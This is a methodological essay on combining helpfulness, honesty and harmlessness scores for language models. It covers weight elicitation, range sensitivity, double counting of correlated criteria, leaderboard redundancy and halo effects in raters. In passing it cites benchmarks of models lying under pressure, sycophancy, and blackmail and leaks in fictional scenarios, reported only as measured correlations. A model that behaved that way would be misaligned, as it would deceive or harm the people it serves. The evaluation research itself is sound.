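The weights an evaluator gets can depend on the elicitation method. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States to compare direct ratios of importance, swing weights, trade-offs and "pricing out", which puts a money value on each change. No method did best on every test. Ratio and swing weights were quite consistent internally and agreed fairly well with each other. Trade-offs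 were the least consistent. Pricing out gave weights unlike those from the other methods, but the closest to those that managers at the Department of Energy had given.

Agreement with the managers is weak evidence that a weight is right, since students or members of the public may care about different things. The internal inconsistency of trade-offs is more worrying, because trade-offs were the most range-sensitive method in Fischer's study. Fischer also found that trade-offs gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did, so a panel that puts harmlessness first would probably give it more weight in step 5 than in steps 2 to 4. Borcherding and colleagues recommend combining trade-offs with pricing out and having an interviewer work through the inconsistencies with each person.

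Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran a larger comparison over the internet. Their 407 participants, mostly students, each described three jobs they were considering and chose up to five attributes. They then weighted the attributes by five methods in random order. For 69% of participants, all the methods put the same job first, and for 56% they ranked all three jobs in the same order.

Their proposed explanation is that people choose their answers from a small stock of numbers, such as multiples of 10, and each method turns those numbers into weights differently. With model E in the comparison, the panel's exact rating for the helpfulness swing would be 9.9 out of 100. A panelist who rounds this to 10 gets an exchange rate of 7.9, which keeps C first, but one who says 15 gets 5.3, which puts A first. The original analytic hierarchy process can't express the panel's view because its scale stops at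 9 to 1 ("extremely more important"), and the panel's exact ratio is 10.1 to 1.

### Plausible ranges and global scales

Range insensitivity may be more reasonable than it looks. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people who judge importance already have a plausible set of options in mind and see no reason to change their judgments when one odd option is added or removed. If the panel was picturing harmlessness scores from 90 to 100 when it gave its weights, it learned nothing new about the value of a harmlessness point from model E's score of 60. On this view, the panel is right to stay at 0.52, and the evaluator is wrong to divide by a range of 38 that the panel never had in mind.

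Monat builds a method on this idea. He calls a scale local if it runs from the worst to the best of the available options, and global if it runs between levels the person would call terrible and excellent from experience or imagination. In his example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale, the cheapest car wins easily, even though it is no better than its rivals in any other respect. It still wins narrowly with a range sensitivity index of 0.62. On a global scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score almost the same, and the car that is best in every other respect comes first.

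In his main experiment, 42 students and staff at an American university evaluated three similar cars by two methods. In one, they set the ends of a global scale and rated importance in general terms. In the other, they gave swing weights for the local ranges. With global scales, all of them ranked the three cars in the expected order. With swing weights, 98% put the expected car first, and 86% placed the second and third cars as expected. An experiment with televisions gave a similar result, and one with guitars showed little difference between the methods. About two thirds of the car participants preferred the global method.

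The experiments are inconclusive, because Monat deliberately chose cases in which local scales were likely to fail and decided what the right answer was. A buyer who would rather save $100 than have one more mile per gallon and a slightly more stylish car has not made an error. Participants' global scales also varied a great deal. The price they considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so two people with the same importance weights could put very different values on a dollar.

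Monat's own example shows a deeper problem with his defence of general importance ratings. He imagines a woman who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money, with ranges of 1 to 1,000 lives and $10,000 to $100,000 in mind. He considers her statement entirely justified within those ranges. But if value is proportional to quantity, her statement implies that a life is worth 10 × $90,000/999, or about $900, which she would surely reject if she saw the figure. People can have a range in mind without having worked out what their weights mean over that range.

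The evidence on whether people ignore accidental ranges is also mixed. When Monat asked 42 people to rate two restaurants, 88% said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew, which supports the idea that people have a wider scale in mind. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others, though Monat objects that those ranges were still effectively local. Irrelevant options also affect actual choices. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which widening the range of prices on offer led to more purchases, because a wider range makes a given price difference feel smaller. Somerville estimated that the average participant would pay about 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

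Monat's fixed scale is useful, and evaluators can keep it without relying on vague ratings of importance. With anchors of 90 and 100 for harmlessness and 40 and 90 for helpfulness, the panel's swings are worth 80 and 50 helpfulness points. The weights are therefore 0.62 and 0.38, and they stay correct when E is added. Monat doubts that swing weights should be used on global scales because this seems to account for the range twice. It does, but the two effects cancel because rescaling divides each score by the range and the swing weight multiplies it by the range again. This leaves exactly the panel's exchange rate.

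Questions about moving from one extreme of a scale to the other can be hard to imagine, so some analysts choose levels nearer the middle. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) asks people how much it would be worth for an average organization to reach the top 10% in one capability while everything else stays the same. For language models, the equivalent question would be how much it is worth to move from a typical harmlessness score to a very good one. The evaluator would have to record both scores, because a model that is typical one year may be below average the next.

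Fixed scales also keep readers from mistaking a small weight for indifference to safety. If four models score between 94 and 98 on harmlessness and the panel cares little about the difference, swing weighting over the observed range may give harmlessness a tiny weight. Monat points out that when every bridge design far exceeds the safety standard, small differences in safety between the designs stop mattering, though safety itself still matters. A weight attached to a wide fixed range is easier to reconcile with that distinction.

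### Weights for helpfulness and harm in AI

No published study seems to have had a panel swing-weight helpfulness against harmlessness for language models over stated score ranges. In the closest work, researchers ask about importance in general, propose a procedure, or ask a different kind of question.

Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren (2025), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, had experts compare five criteria in pairs: fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. The experts could hedge with phrases such as "at least medium importance", which a version of the analytic hierarchy process then converted into weights for ranking seven models. The method handles hesitation about words well, but it doesn't address range insensitivity, because "medium importance" doesn't specify a criterion's worst and best levels. An expert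 who is certain of a phrase can still have a much narrower range in mind than another expert who uses it.

*Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, varies the weights with the question. Its judging instructions offer five pairs of weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1.0 and 0.0 for completely harmless questions to 0.0 and 1.0 at the other end. Equal weights are for grey areas in which the answers present a real dilemma. The judge picks a pair after scoring all the answers. Varying the weights makes sense in that a harmless question leaves little harm to weigh. Still, whoever wrote the instructions chose the five pairs, and a judge who has already seen the scores could pick the weights that favour a particular answer.

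*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a broader consultation, in which seven groups, including regulators, affected communities and industry, would each submit weights for different risks. A formula would then set how much each group counts, based partly on its expertise. Combining these weights is safe only if every group has the same score ranges in mind. Suppose two groups both value a harmlessness point at 8 helpfulness points, but one is thinking of harmlessness scores from 94 to 98 and the other of scores from 60 to 98. They would submit harmlessness weights of 0.52 and 0.91, which average 0.71. Applied to the narrow range, that average implies an exchange rate of 18.6 and puts D first. Applied to the wide range, it implies a rate of 2.0 and puts A first. Both groups would reject either ranking, because they agree on a rate of 8.

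A panel may also be unable to settle on one number. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) lets people declare a set of acceptable weights and picks a winner only when every weighting in the set gives the same winner. It applies this method to human ratings of AI systems on four criteria, one of which is trust, ethics and safety. It does not claim that the declared trade-offs represent what any stakeholders want, and it uses a second dataset to test whether comparisons between pairs of answers can reveal the acceptable weights. A panel that would commit only to a rate between 6 and 9 could still conclude that C beats B and D, and that A beats B, but not whether A or C is best.

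It may be easiest to ask people about concrete proposals. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) gives the example of a strict chatbot that gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, and a lenient one with rates of 1% and 2%. The decision maker can also mix the two versions at random, and asks each stakeholder only whether a given mix is acceptable. A regulator who allows harmful replies to at most 0.3% of risky prompts would accept only mixes that use the lenient version at most one eighth of the time. The method looks for the mix that the fewest stakeholders reject, so nobody has to state a weight.

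An evaluator who wants a weight could ask a panel to choose between the same two chatbots. The strict one has 0.8 points fewer harmful replies and 10 points more refusals. Anyone who prefers it, and who trades the two errors off at a constant rate, must think that one point of harmful replies is at least as bad as 12.5 points of refusals. Choices between further pairs with different rates would set closer upper and lower bounds on that number, and panelists would see the range they were judging each time.

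## Counting overlapping criteria twice

If two criteria reward the same quality, that quality can get too much weight even when the evaluator has chosen a reasonable exchange rate for every criterion. The usual warning sign is a high correlation between the two criteria. But correlations also change effective weights when nothing has been counted twice, even if every criterion has the same spread, so it is easy to confuse this effect with double counting.

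### Three criteria with equal spreads

Suppose an evaluator converts helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to z-scores and gives each a weight of one third. All variances are then 1, and the effective weight of criterion $i$ depends only on the correlations $r_{ij}$:

$$e_i = \frac{1+\sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}}{\sum_m \big(1+\sum_{j \neq m} r_{mj}\big)}$$

The numerator is 1 plus the criterion's correlations with the others, and the denominator adds up the numerators of all the criteria. Without correlations, each effective weight is one third. If helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.7 and harmlessness is uncorrelated with both, the numerators are 1.7, 1.7 and 1. They add up to 4.4, so harmlessness has an effective weight of 1/4.4, or 22.7%. A negative correlation between harmlessness and the other two lowers it further:

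| Correlation of harmlessness with each of the others | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.6% | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| −0.3 | 43.8% | 43.8% | 12.5% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the first row, a model that is one standard deviation above average on helpfulness is typically 0.7 above average on honesty too, which puts its composite (1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.57 above average. For a model that is one standard deviation above average on harmlessness, the composite is typically only 0.33 above average. In the second row that figure falls to 0.13, because the model tends to be 0.3 below average on each of the other two criteria.

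The exchange rate, one standard deviation for one, is the same in every row.

Paruolo and colleagues use the same correlation, 0.7, between teaching and administration in a second version of their university dean example, where publications are uncorrelated with both. The squared correlation with the composite is 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the others. They imagine a faculty member complaining that teaching counts three times as much as research. By effective weights, it counts 1.7 times as much. The ratio of the squared correlations is the square of that number, which makes the imbalance look worse.

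### Where correlations come from

Two criteria can be correlated because they use the same items or the same definition. For example, Kashyap and colleagues' honesty score also rewards informative answers, so an evasive answer scores lower on honesty and probably loses the helpfulness comparison too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case among 19 models. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test after adjustment for general knowledge, though the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the paper treats the result as agreement between two measures of that behavior, not as evidence about safety in general.

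A shared ability can produce a correlation between criteria with quite different definitions. A model that knows more can give better advice and also avoid more false statements. (Raters can create correlations too, by letting one impression color another.)

Some correlations arise by chance from which models are in the table. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models, but 0.02 among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, about the share expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Adding model E to models A to D changes the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness from −0.99 to 0.28.

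### When overlap is double counting

Double counting in the strict sense distorts the exchange rate between criteria. Suppose a helpfulness rubric already deducts points for false statements, and the evaluator adds a separate honesty score. Each false statement now lowers the composite score twice, so avoiding one is worth more than the stated weight of honesty implies. This distortion occurs even if the two scores are uncorrelated, for instance because the models that make fewer false statements do worse on the rest of the rubric.

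A composite can include two distinct values without double counting, even if they are correlated. If larger models tend to be both more helpful and more honest, their users benefit in two ways. Suppose two models are both one standard deviation above average on helpfulness and average on harmlessness, but one is a standard deviation above average on honesty and the other is a standard deviation below. With equal weights, the more honest model leads by 0.67. If an evaluator dropped honesty as redundant, the models would tie despite this difference.

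Evaluators can find double counting by reading the scoring rules and listing which behaviors raise or lower each score. For any pair of criteria, they can also ask whether a gain on one would still be worth having if the other stayed the same. A high correlation between two scores is a good reason to make both checks, but a correlation can't replace either of them.

If an evaluator promised that harmlessness would account for a third of the variance, 22.7% is still too low, and removing duplicate criteria may not fix that.

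### How many signals a leaderboard contains

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, a preprint from March 2026, estimate how much of a set of test results is statistically redundant. They put the scores in a table of tests and models and subtract each test's mean. They then break the remaining variation down into principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted combinations of the tests, ordered by how much variance each captures. If the components have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the effective dimensionality is

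$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Effective dimensionality equals 1 if one component captures all the variance and $K$ if $K$ components share it equally. For z-scores, the formula reduces to the square of the number of criteria divided by the sum of all squared entries in their correlation matrix. The three criteria in the first row of the table above have an effective dimensionality of 9/(3 + 2 × 0.49) = 2.26.

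For the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the result was 1.7 across 4,576 models and between 1.49 and 2.20 in seven subgroups. The most redundant pair was MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in the subgroups. Among 188 well-known models, GPQA and MuSR also had a fairly high correlation of 0.69. Categories within a single test can be redundant too. A leaderboard for function calling, in which models write commands for other software, has 20 categories that fall into seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript form one group, with correlations of up to 0.84.

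Dropping MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, and about 97% of model pairs kept their order. But the top model fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places (about 2% of the length of the list). This is partly because dropping the test also changed the weights. MMLU-Pro and BBH together had one third of the nominal weight before, and BBH alone had one fifth afterwards. Dropping IFEval, the test least correlated with the others, changed the effective dimensionality by 0.30, and about 91.5% of pairs kept their order.

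Agreement with the original ranking is a poor guide to which tests to keep. Sha and Zhao searched for the four tests that best reproduced the full ranking, and the best set included both MMLU-Pro and BBH. This is expected because the full ranking gives double weight to what those two tests both measure, and a subset has to do something similar to match it.

Effective dimensionality also ignores the sign of a correlation. For models A to D, helpfulness and harmlessness have an effective dimensionality of 1.01, so they look like one signal, although they rank the models in opposite orders. Sha and Zhao avoid this mistake with a separate check that flags only positive correlations above 0.9, and they recommend keeping tests with strong negative correlations. They also prove that if two z-scores have a correlation of $\rho$, no composite with positive weights can have a correlation above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$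 with both. For models A to D, this limit is 0.07.

The main caveat is that two tests with matching results may measure the same ability or different abilities that current models happen to share. The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Scores on MATH Level 5 and MuSR correlated at −0.64 among the 188 models and about 0.50 among all 4,576, largely because the two groups contain different mixes of model sizes.

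### Safety tests that track capability

The best-known evidence that safety scores overlap with general capability comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They standardized the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests and used the first principal component, which captured about 71% of the variance, as a capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with a range of safety and alignment tests, all scored so that higher is better:

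| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in short conversations | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when it doesn't | −0.37 |
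| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they call safetywashing.

The table also suggests that the correlation of 0.7 in the three-criterion example is realistic. If MT-Bench and TruthfulQA had only capability in common, their correlation would be about 0.79 × 0.81 = 0.64. A composite that used them to measure helpfulness and honesty would reward knowledge twice, even though helpfulness and honesty are different values. The remedy in that case is a better honesty test.

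Such a test can change the effective weights substantially. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models state falsehoods under pressure separately from whether they know the facts. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. If the correlation between honesty and helpfulness were −0.6 instead of 0.7, the effective weight of harmlessness in the three-criterion example would rise from 23% to 56%, even if the harmlessness test and the nominal weights stayed the same.

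Later studies of how models behave have mostly found weaker links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.10 between its safety score and users' ratings of models in head-to-head comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests and found that its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41.

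The correlation between safety and capability also depends on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, MMLU accuracy correlated at 0.76 with the headline score but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe. Scores on tests of safety knowledge usually correlate with capability, but the correlations for tests of conduct vary in both size and sign, so it is too broad to say that safety correlates with capability.

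### Remedies and the values they can remove

The European Commission's pocket guide advises makers of composite scores to consider whether their weights should account for correlations. Several methods do this, and they produce very different scores. The following table applies them to the three-criterion example in which harmlessness is uncorrelated with the other two. The middle columns show each method's weights on the original z-scores.

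| Remedy | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Effective weight of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 23% |
| Drop honesty | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| One shared weight for helpfulness and honesty | 25% | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| Similarity-based weights | 27% | 27% | 46% | 46% |
| First principal component | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove from honesty what helpfulness predicts | 1% | 58% | 41% | 33% |
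| Decorrelate both equally | 30% | 30% | 40% | 33% |

**Merging or dropping criteria.** Merging assumes that two criteria measure the same thing, and dropping one assumes that the other will remain a good substitute. Merging two tests of the same behavior is usually safe, and having more prompts reduces noise. Sha and Zhao suggest that if two tests have a correlation above 0.9, one can be dropped without losing information. That is true for the models already tested, but the correlation may not hold afterward. If the composite drops honesty, for example, a developer can make a model more helpful and less honest without losing points. If two definitions overlap only in part, it is better to remove the overlapping part, such as the helpfulness rubric's deduction for false statements.

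**Grouping criteria under one shared weight** assumes that the group is the thing being valued. *Chapter 6 Weights*, from the documentation of an index of inclusive growth, warns that giving equal weights to its 27 indicators could count common trends twice, and describes equal weights for broader groups, or pillars, as another option. In the three-criterion example, grouping means that a model must score two standard deviations higher on honesty to make up for scoring one lower on harmlessness. Anyone who considers the two equally important would then be giving honesty half the weight they intended.

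Three of HELM Safety's five tests (SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam) mainly measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so that behavior has a nominal weight of 60%. Grouping these three tests and weighting the group, the bias test and XSTest equally would reduce that weight to 33%. But HarmBench's own weight would fall from 20% to 11%, and Grok-4's poor result there would lower its score relative to GPT-5's by 0.06 points instead of 0.11. Grok-4 did well on the other two tests in the group, so HarmBench detects a weakness that they miss.

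**Similarity-based weights.** *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a more gradual version of grouping. The evaluator defines a distance between tests, and a formula makes nearby tests share weight. Every test keeps some weight, near-copies get nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy affects only the tests close to it. This prevents someone from skewing a benchmark by adding many versions of one task.

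Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that always giving a cluster of near-copies the same total weight as a single test conflicts with treating near-copies alike. Suppose one test is isolated and three others are moving closer together. If two of the three merge before they reach the third, the third ends up with a quarter of the total weight. If all three stay equally far apart as they converge, each gets a sixth. Two almost identical sets of tests could therefore have quite different weights.

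The evaluator still has to supply the distance between criteria, and the distinction between statistical and value overlap matters again here. The percentages in the table come from a simple rule that divides each criterion's weight by the sum of its correlations with all the criteria, including itself. This rule is not one of Berriaud and Wattenhofer's. Because it treats correlation as similarity, it lowers the weight of honesty even if honesty is a separate value. A distance based on scoring rules would avoid this, but someone would have to judge how similar the scoring rules are.

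**Principal components.** Using the first principal component as the composite assumes that whatever varies most across the models is what matters. It also gives overlapping criteria more weight. In the example, harmlessness gets no weight because it is uncorrelated with the other two criteria. If its correlation with each of them were −0.3, its weight would be negative, and a model would lose points for becoming safer. Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights ignore the value judgments behind an index and are hard to explain. They mention an index of product market regulation whose developers replaced principal components with a simpler method.

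A statistical model with one general factor has a similar effect. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the Open LLM Leaderboard's models by general ability alone, only one model from the top 1% stayed there. In their analysis, chat-style instruction tuning was associated with a gain of 1.82 units in the ability specific to IFEval and a loss of 0.22 in general ability. A ranking by the general factor would leave out that gain, although following instructions is much of what people mean by helpfulness. The method made sense for Ren and colleagues because they wanted to isolate what capability tests have in common.

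**Decorrelation.** An evaluator can subtract from honesty the part that helpfulness predicts and standardize what is left. With a correlation of 0.7, the new honesty score is

$$\frac{\text{honesty} - 0.7 \times \text{helpfulness}}{\sqrt{1-0.7^2}} = 1.40 \times \text{honesty} - 0.98 \times \text{helpfulness}$$

The new score is uncorrelated with helpfulness, and each of the three terms now accounts for exactly a third of the composite's variance. But helpfulness has a weight of −0.98 in the new score, which almost cancels its weight of 1 as a separate term. If a model became one standard deviation more helpful, with the same honesty and harmlessness, its composite score would barely rise. Subtracting honesty from helpfulness instead would leave honesty with almost no weight. The method assumes that the shared part belongs to one of the two criteria, and the data can't show which.

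Adjusting both criteria equally is milder. It lowers their weights to 30% each and gives all three criteria an effective weight of one third, but it still makes honesty count for less just because helpful models tend to be honest.

Some evaluators may want to subtract general capability from a safety score. This is reasonable for studying whether safety research has achieved more than larger models would have brought anyway, which was Ren and colleagues' concern. But the adjusted score would mislead a buyer. If a more capable model gives fewer dangerous answers because it understands the questions better, its users are safer, and the adjusted score would hide that improvement.

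## Halo effects in helpfulness and honesty ratings

Raters can create a correlation between two criteria that is not in the answers. Someone who likes an answer may rate it highly for both helpfulness and honesty, even if it deserves only one of those high ratings. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" when an overall impression, or an impression of one quality, affects the ratings of other qualities.

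### True correlation and halo error

Thorndike (1920) noticed halo effects in military ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Across three of the raters, physique ratings correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. That judge's intelligence ratings correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character.

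Thorndike called the correlations between ratings of officers' different qualities "too high and too even". A strong body may help an officer lead, but it is weak evidence about his character, so the true correlations would probably vary more. He concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or inferior and let that feeling affect every rating.

A high correlation between ratings is not always a mistake, because some people really are good at several things. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, Solomonson and Lance (1997) call the actual correlation between qualities "true halo" and the effect of a rater's general impression on specific ratings "halo error". They found no relationship between the two, so knowing that two qualities are actually correlated doesn't tell an evaluator how much halo error to expect.

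Correlations between ratings are also a poor guide to the true correlations between the qualities being rated. In the experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotaped performances in which the true correlations varied widely. The correlations in their ratings reliably differed only when the true correlations were extremely different.

### How an impression enters the composite

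A simple model shows what halo does to a composite. Let $q_i$ be an answer's true quality on criterion $i$, $G$ the rater's overall impression, $s$ the share of it that enters each rating, and $\varepsilon_i$ random noise. The rating is

$$r_i = q_i + sG + \varepsilon_i$$

and the composite is

$$C = \sum_i w_iq_i + \sum_i w_isG + \sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i$$

The rater's overall impression adds $sG$ to the score on every criterion. If the weights add up to 1, it adds the full $sG$ to the combined score, however many criteria there are. Noise makes some scores too high and others too low, so it partly cancels out.

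Suppose the true qualities are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The impression is unrelated to them and adds 0.5 to the variance of every rating, and noise adds another 0.5. With equal weights, the composite's variance divides up as follows:

| Criteria in the composite | True qualities | Impression | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
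| 10 | 15% | 77% | 8% |

Evaluators often split a broad judgment into several criteria to make it more careful. If the same rater scores all of them, the total can depend mostly on whether the rater liked the answer.

A model's overall score averages over many answers, which removes some of the halo effect. Impressions that depend on the rater's mood mostly cancel out, but those caused by something the model does in every answer, such as writing confidently, remain in the average.

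The damage also depends on what the impression $G$ is based on. If $G$ is the weighted average of the true qualities, with the same weights as the composite, halo makes the separate ratings less distinct but multiplies every composite by $1+s$ (apart from noise), so the order of the models doesn't change.

If a rater's overall impression comes from one criterion, the trade-off between criteria changes. Suppose an honesty rating rises by 0.3 points for every extra point of helpfulness, while a separate test measures harmlessness. With equal weights, a helpfulness point adds 1.3 times as much to the combined score as a harmlessness point. A gain of 0.77 points in helpfulness therefore offsets the loss of one point in harmlessness, although the stated weights imply that it should take a full point.

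Ratings alone cannot show how much of a correlation comes from the halo effect. In the three-criterion example, each rating has a variance of 2 and each pair of ratings has a covariance of 0.5, so the correlation is 0.25. Ratings with no halo effect would have the same variances and correlations if the true qualities had a covariance of 0.5 and the noise had a variance of 1.

A low correlation between helpfulness and honesty ratings does not rule out a halo effect. Suppose the true scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the rater's overall impression adds 0.2 to the variance of both ratings and independent noise adds 0.6, the observed correlation is (0.8 + 0.2)/1.8 = 0.56. Because this is below 0.8, a naive comparison would suggest "negative halo". *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalyzed data from two earlier studies and found support for this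 explanation, in which inaccurate ratings hide a positive halo.

These problems have made researchers wary of halo measures. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, noted that halo had no agreed definition. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, argued that the main elements of the traditional view, including the idea that halo is common and harmful, were wrong or problematic. They called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

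### Correlations in rating datasets

Developers use large collections of rated answers to train and judge assistants, and some of the attributes in them are almost indistinguishable. *HelpSteer* (2023) and its successor *HelpSteer2* (2024) contain ratings by human annotators on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. The other four attributes correlate with helpfulness as follows:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
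|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |

Correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so they share 89% of their variance. The difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. If an evaluator used correctness as the honesty criterion and averaged it with helpfulness, the average would rank answers in almost the same order as either rating alone.

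Much of this correlation is probably real, because a wrong answer to a factual question rarely helps. The increase from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 is also partly statistical. The standard deviation of helpfulness rose from 0.98 to 1.27, which alone would have raised the correlation to about 0.92 if the scatter around the relationship had stayed the same. *HelpSteer2* attributes the weaker correlation with coherence to the stronger models that wrote the answers, since most of those answers were coherent. It interprets the falling correlations for complexity and verbosity as a sign that these features influenced the annotators less, which would mean a smaller halo effect from long or elaborate answers.

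In UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, the language model GPT-4 rated answers from 17 models from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, according to *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025). The definitions overlap. *UltraFeedback* (2023) says a helpful answer has to be accurate and a truthful one must not make up facts. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) quotes the definition of honesty, which is being open about whether one knows the answer and how uncertain one is.

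The evidence of correlation is less direct for UltraFeedback than for HelpSteer2. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) trained a model to infer from a few choices whether a user cared about helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness. The model had more trouble separating honesty from truthfulness, and the paper suggests that choices based on these two criteria are more strongly correlated because their meanings are similar.

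*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how often two correlated attributes would favor different answers. If the differences between two answers follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the probability is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

The paper uses a correlation of 0.9 between honesty and truthfulness as an illustration, not as a measurement of UltraFeedback. At that value, the two attributes favor different answers in 14% of pairs, compared with 50% if they are uncorrelated. Those pairs contain nearly all the information about whether a rater can tell honesty from truthfulness, so an evaluator can check this by looking at them first.

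A halo effect is a more likely explanation when a correlation involves style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying factors that explain why several ratings move together. Correctness, completeness and style all had high loadings on one factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81), while safety had a loading of only 0.10. The loadings on all three factors in the analysis together imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style.

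Style and correctness seem unlikely to be that closely related naturally, though good writers may also know more. The low loading for safety doesn't prove that GPT-4o judges safety independently, since few Arena-Hard requests are likely to raise safety questions. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a composite of helpfulness, honesty and safety would count the impression of quality twice, which usually lowers the effective weight of safety.

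Model judges don't always rate different criteria so similarly. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o scored what surgeons said to trainees on six criteria, including encouragement and urgency. The average size of the correlations between criteria was 0.26, and the highest was 0.63, between urgency and actionability.

### Crowd workers rating one criterion or five

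Researchers can detect halo effects by changing how people rate the same material. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) collected 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Workers rated each text from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. They rated one criterion per task in one condition and all five at once in the other.

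The average ratings hardly differed between the two conditions, but a worker's five ratings of a text were closer together in the second. Their variance fell by 37% for reviews (from 0.538 to 0.338) and 28% for profiles (from 0.558 to 0.404). A shared impression would produce this pattern. Some of the drop may be due to haste, because ticking the same box five times is quick, but both causes affect a composite in much the same way.

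Some workers in Ito and Kashima's comparison rated several criteria in separate tasks, and some took part in both conditions. The tasks were released on different days to limit carryover, but workers who remembered a text could still have been influenced by their earlier impression of it. That would make the two conditions more alike, so the true effect of rating everything together may be larger than measured.

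### The 2026 audit of essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough study so far of halo in language-model judges. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analyses before collecting the data.

Good essays tend to be good in several respects, so the raw correlations between competencies are high. The audit therefore measured residual halo, the correlation that remains after accounting for how good the essay is. The calculation has three steps:

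1. Fit a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the competency.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one and standardize the difference, which is called the residual.
3. For each rater, calculate the correlation between the residuals for every pair of competencies, and average these correlations.

A rater who gives certain essays more than expected for grammar, and also more than expected for argument, will have a positive residual halo. The prediction comes from a many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the item response models used for saturated tests. In this model, the log-odds of a rater giving essay $n$ score $k$ instead of $k-1$ are

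$$\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_d-\rho_r-\tau_k$$

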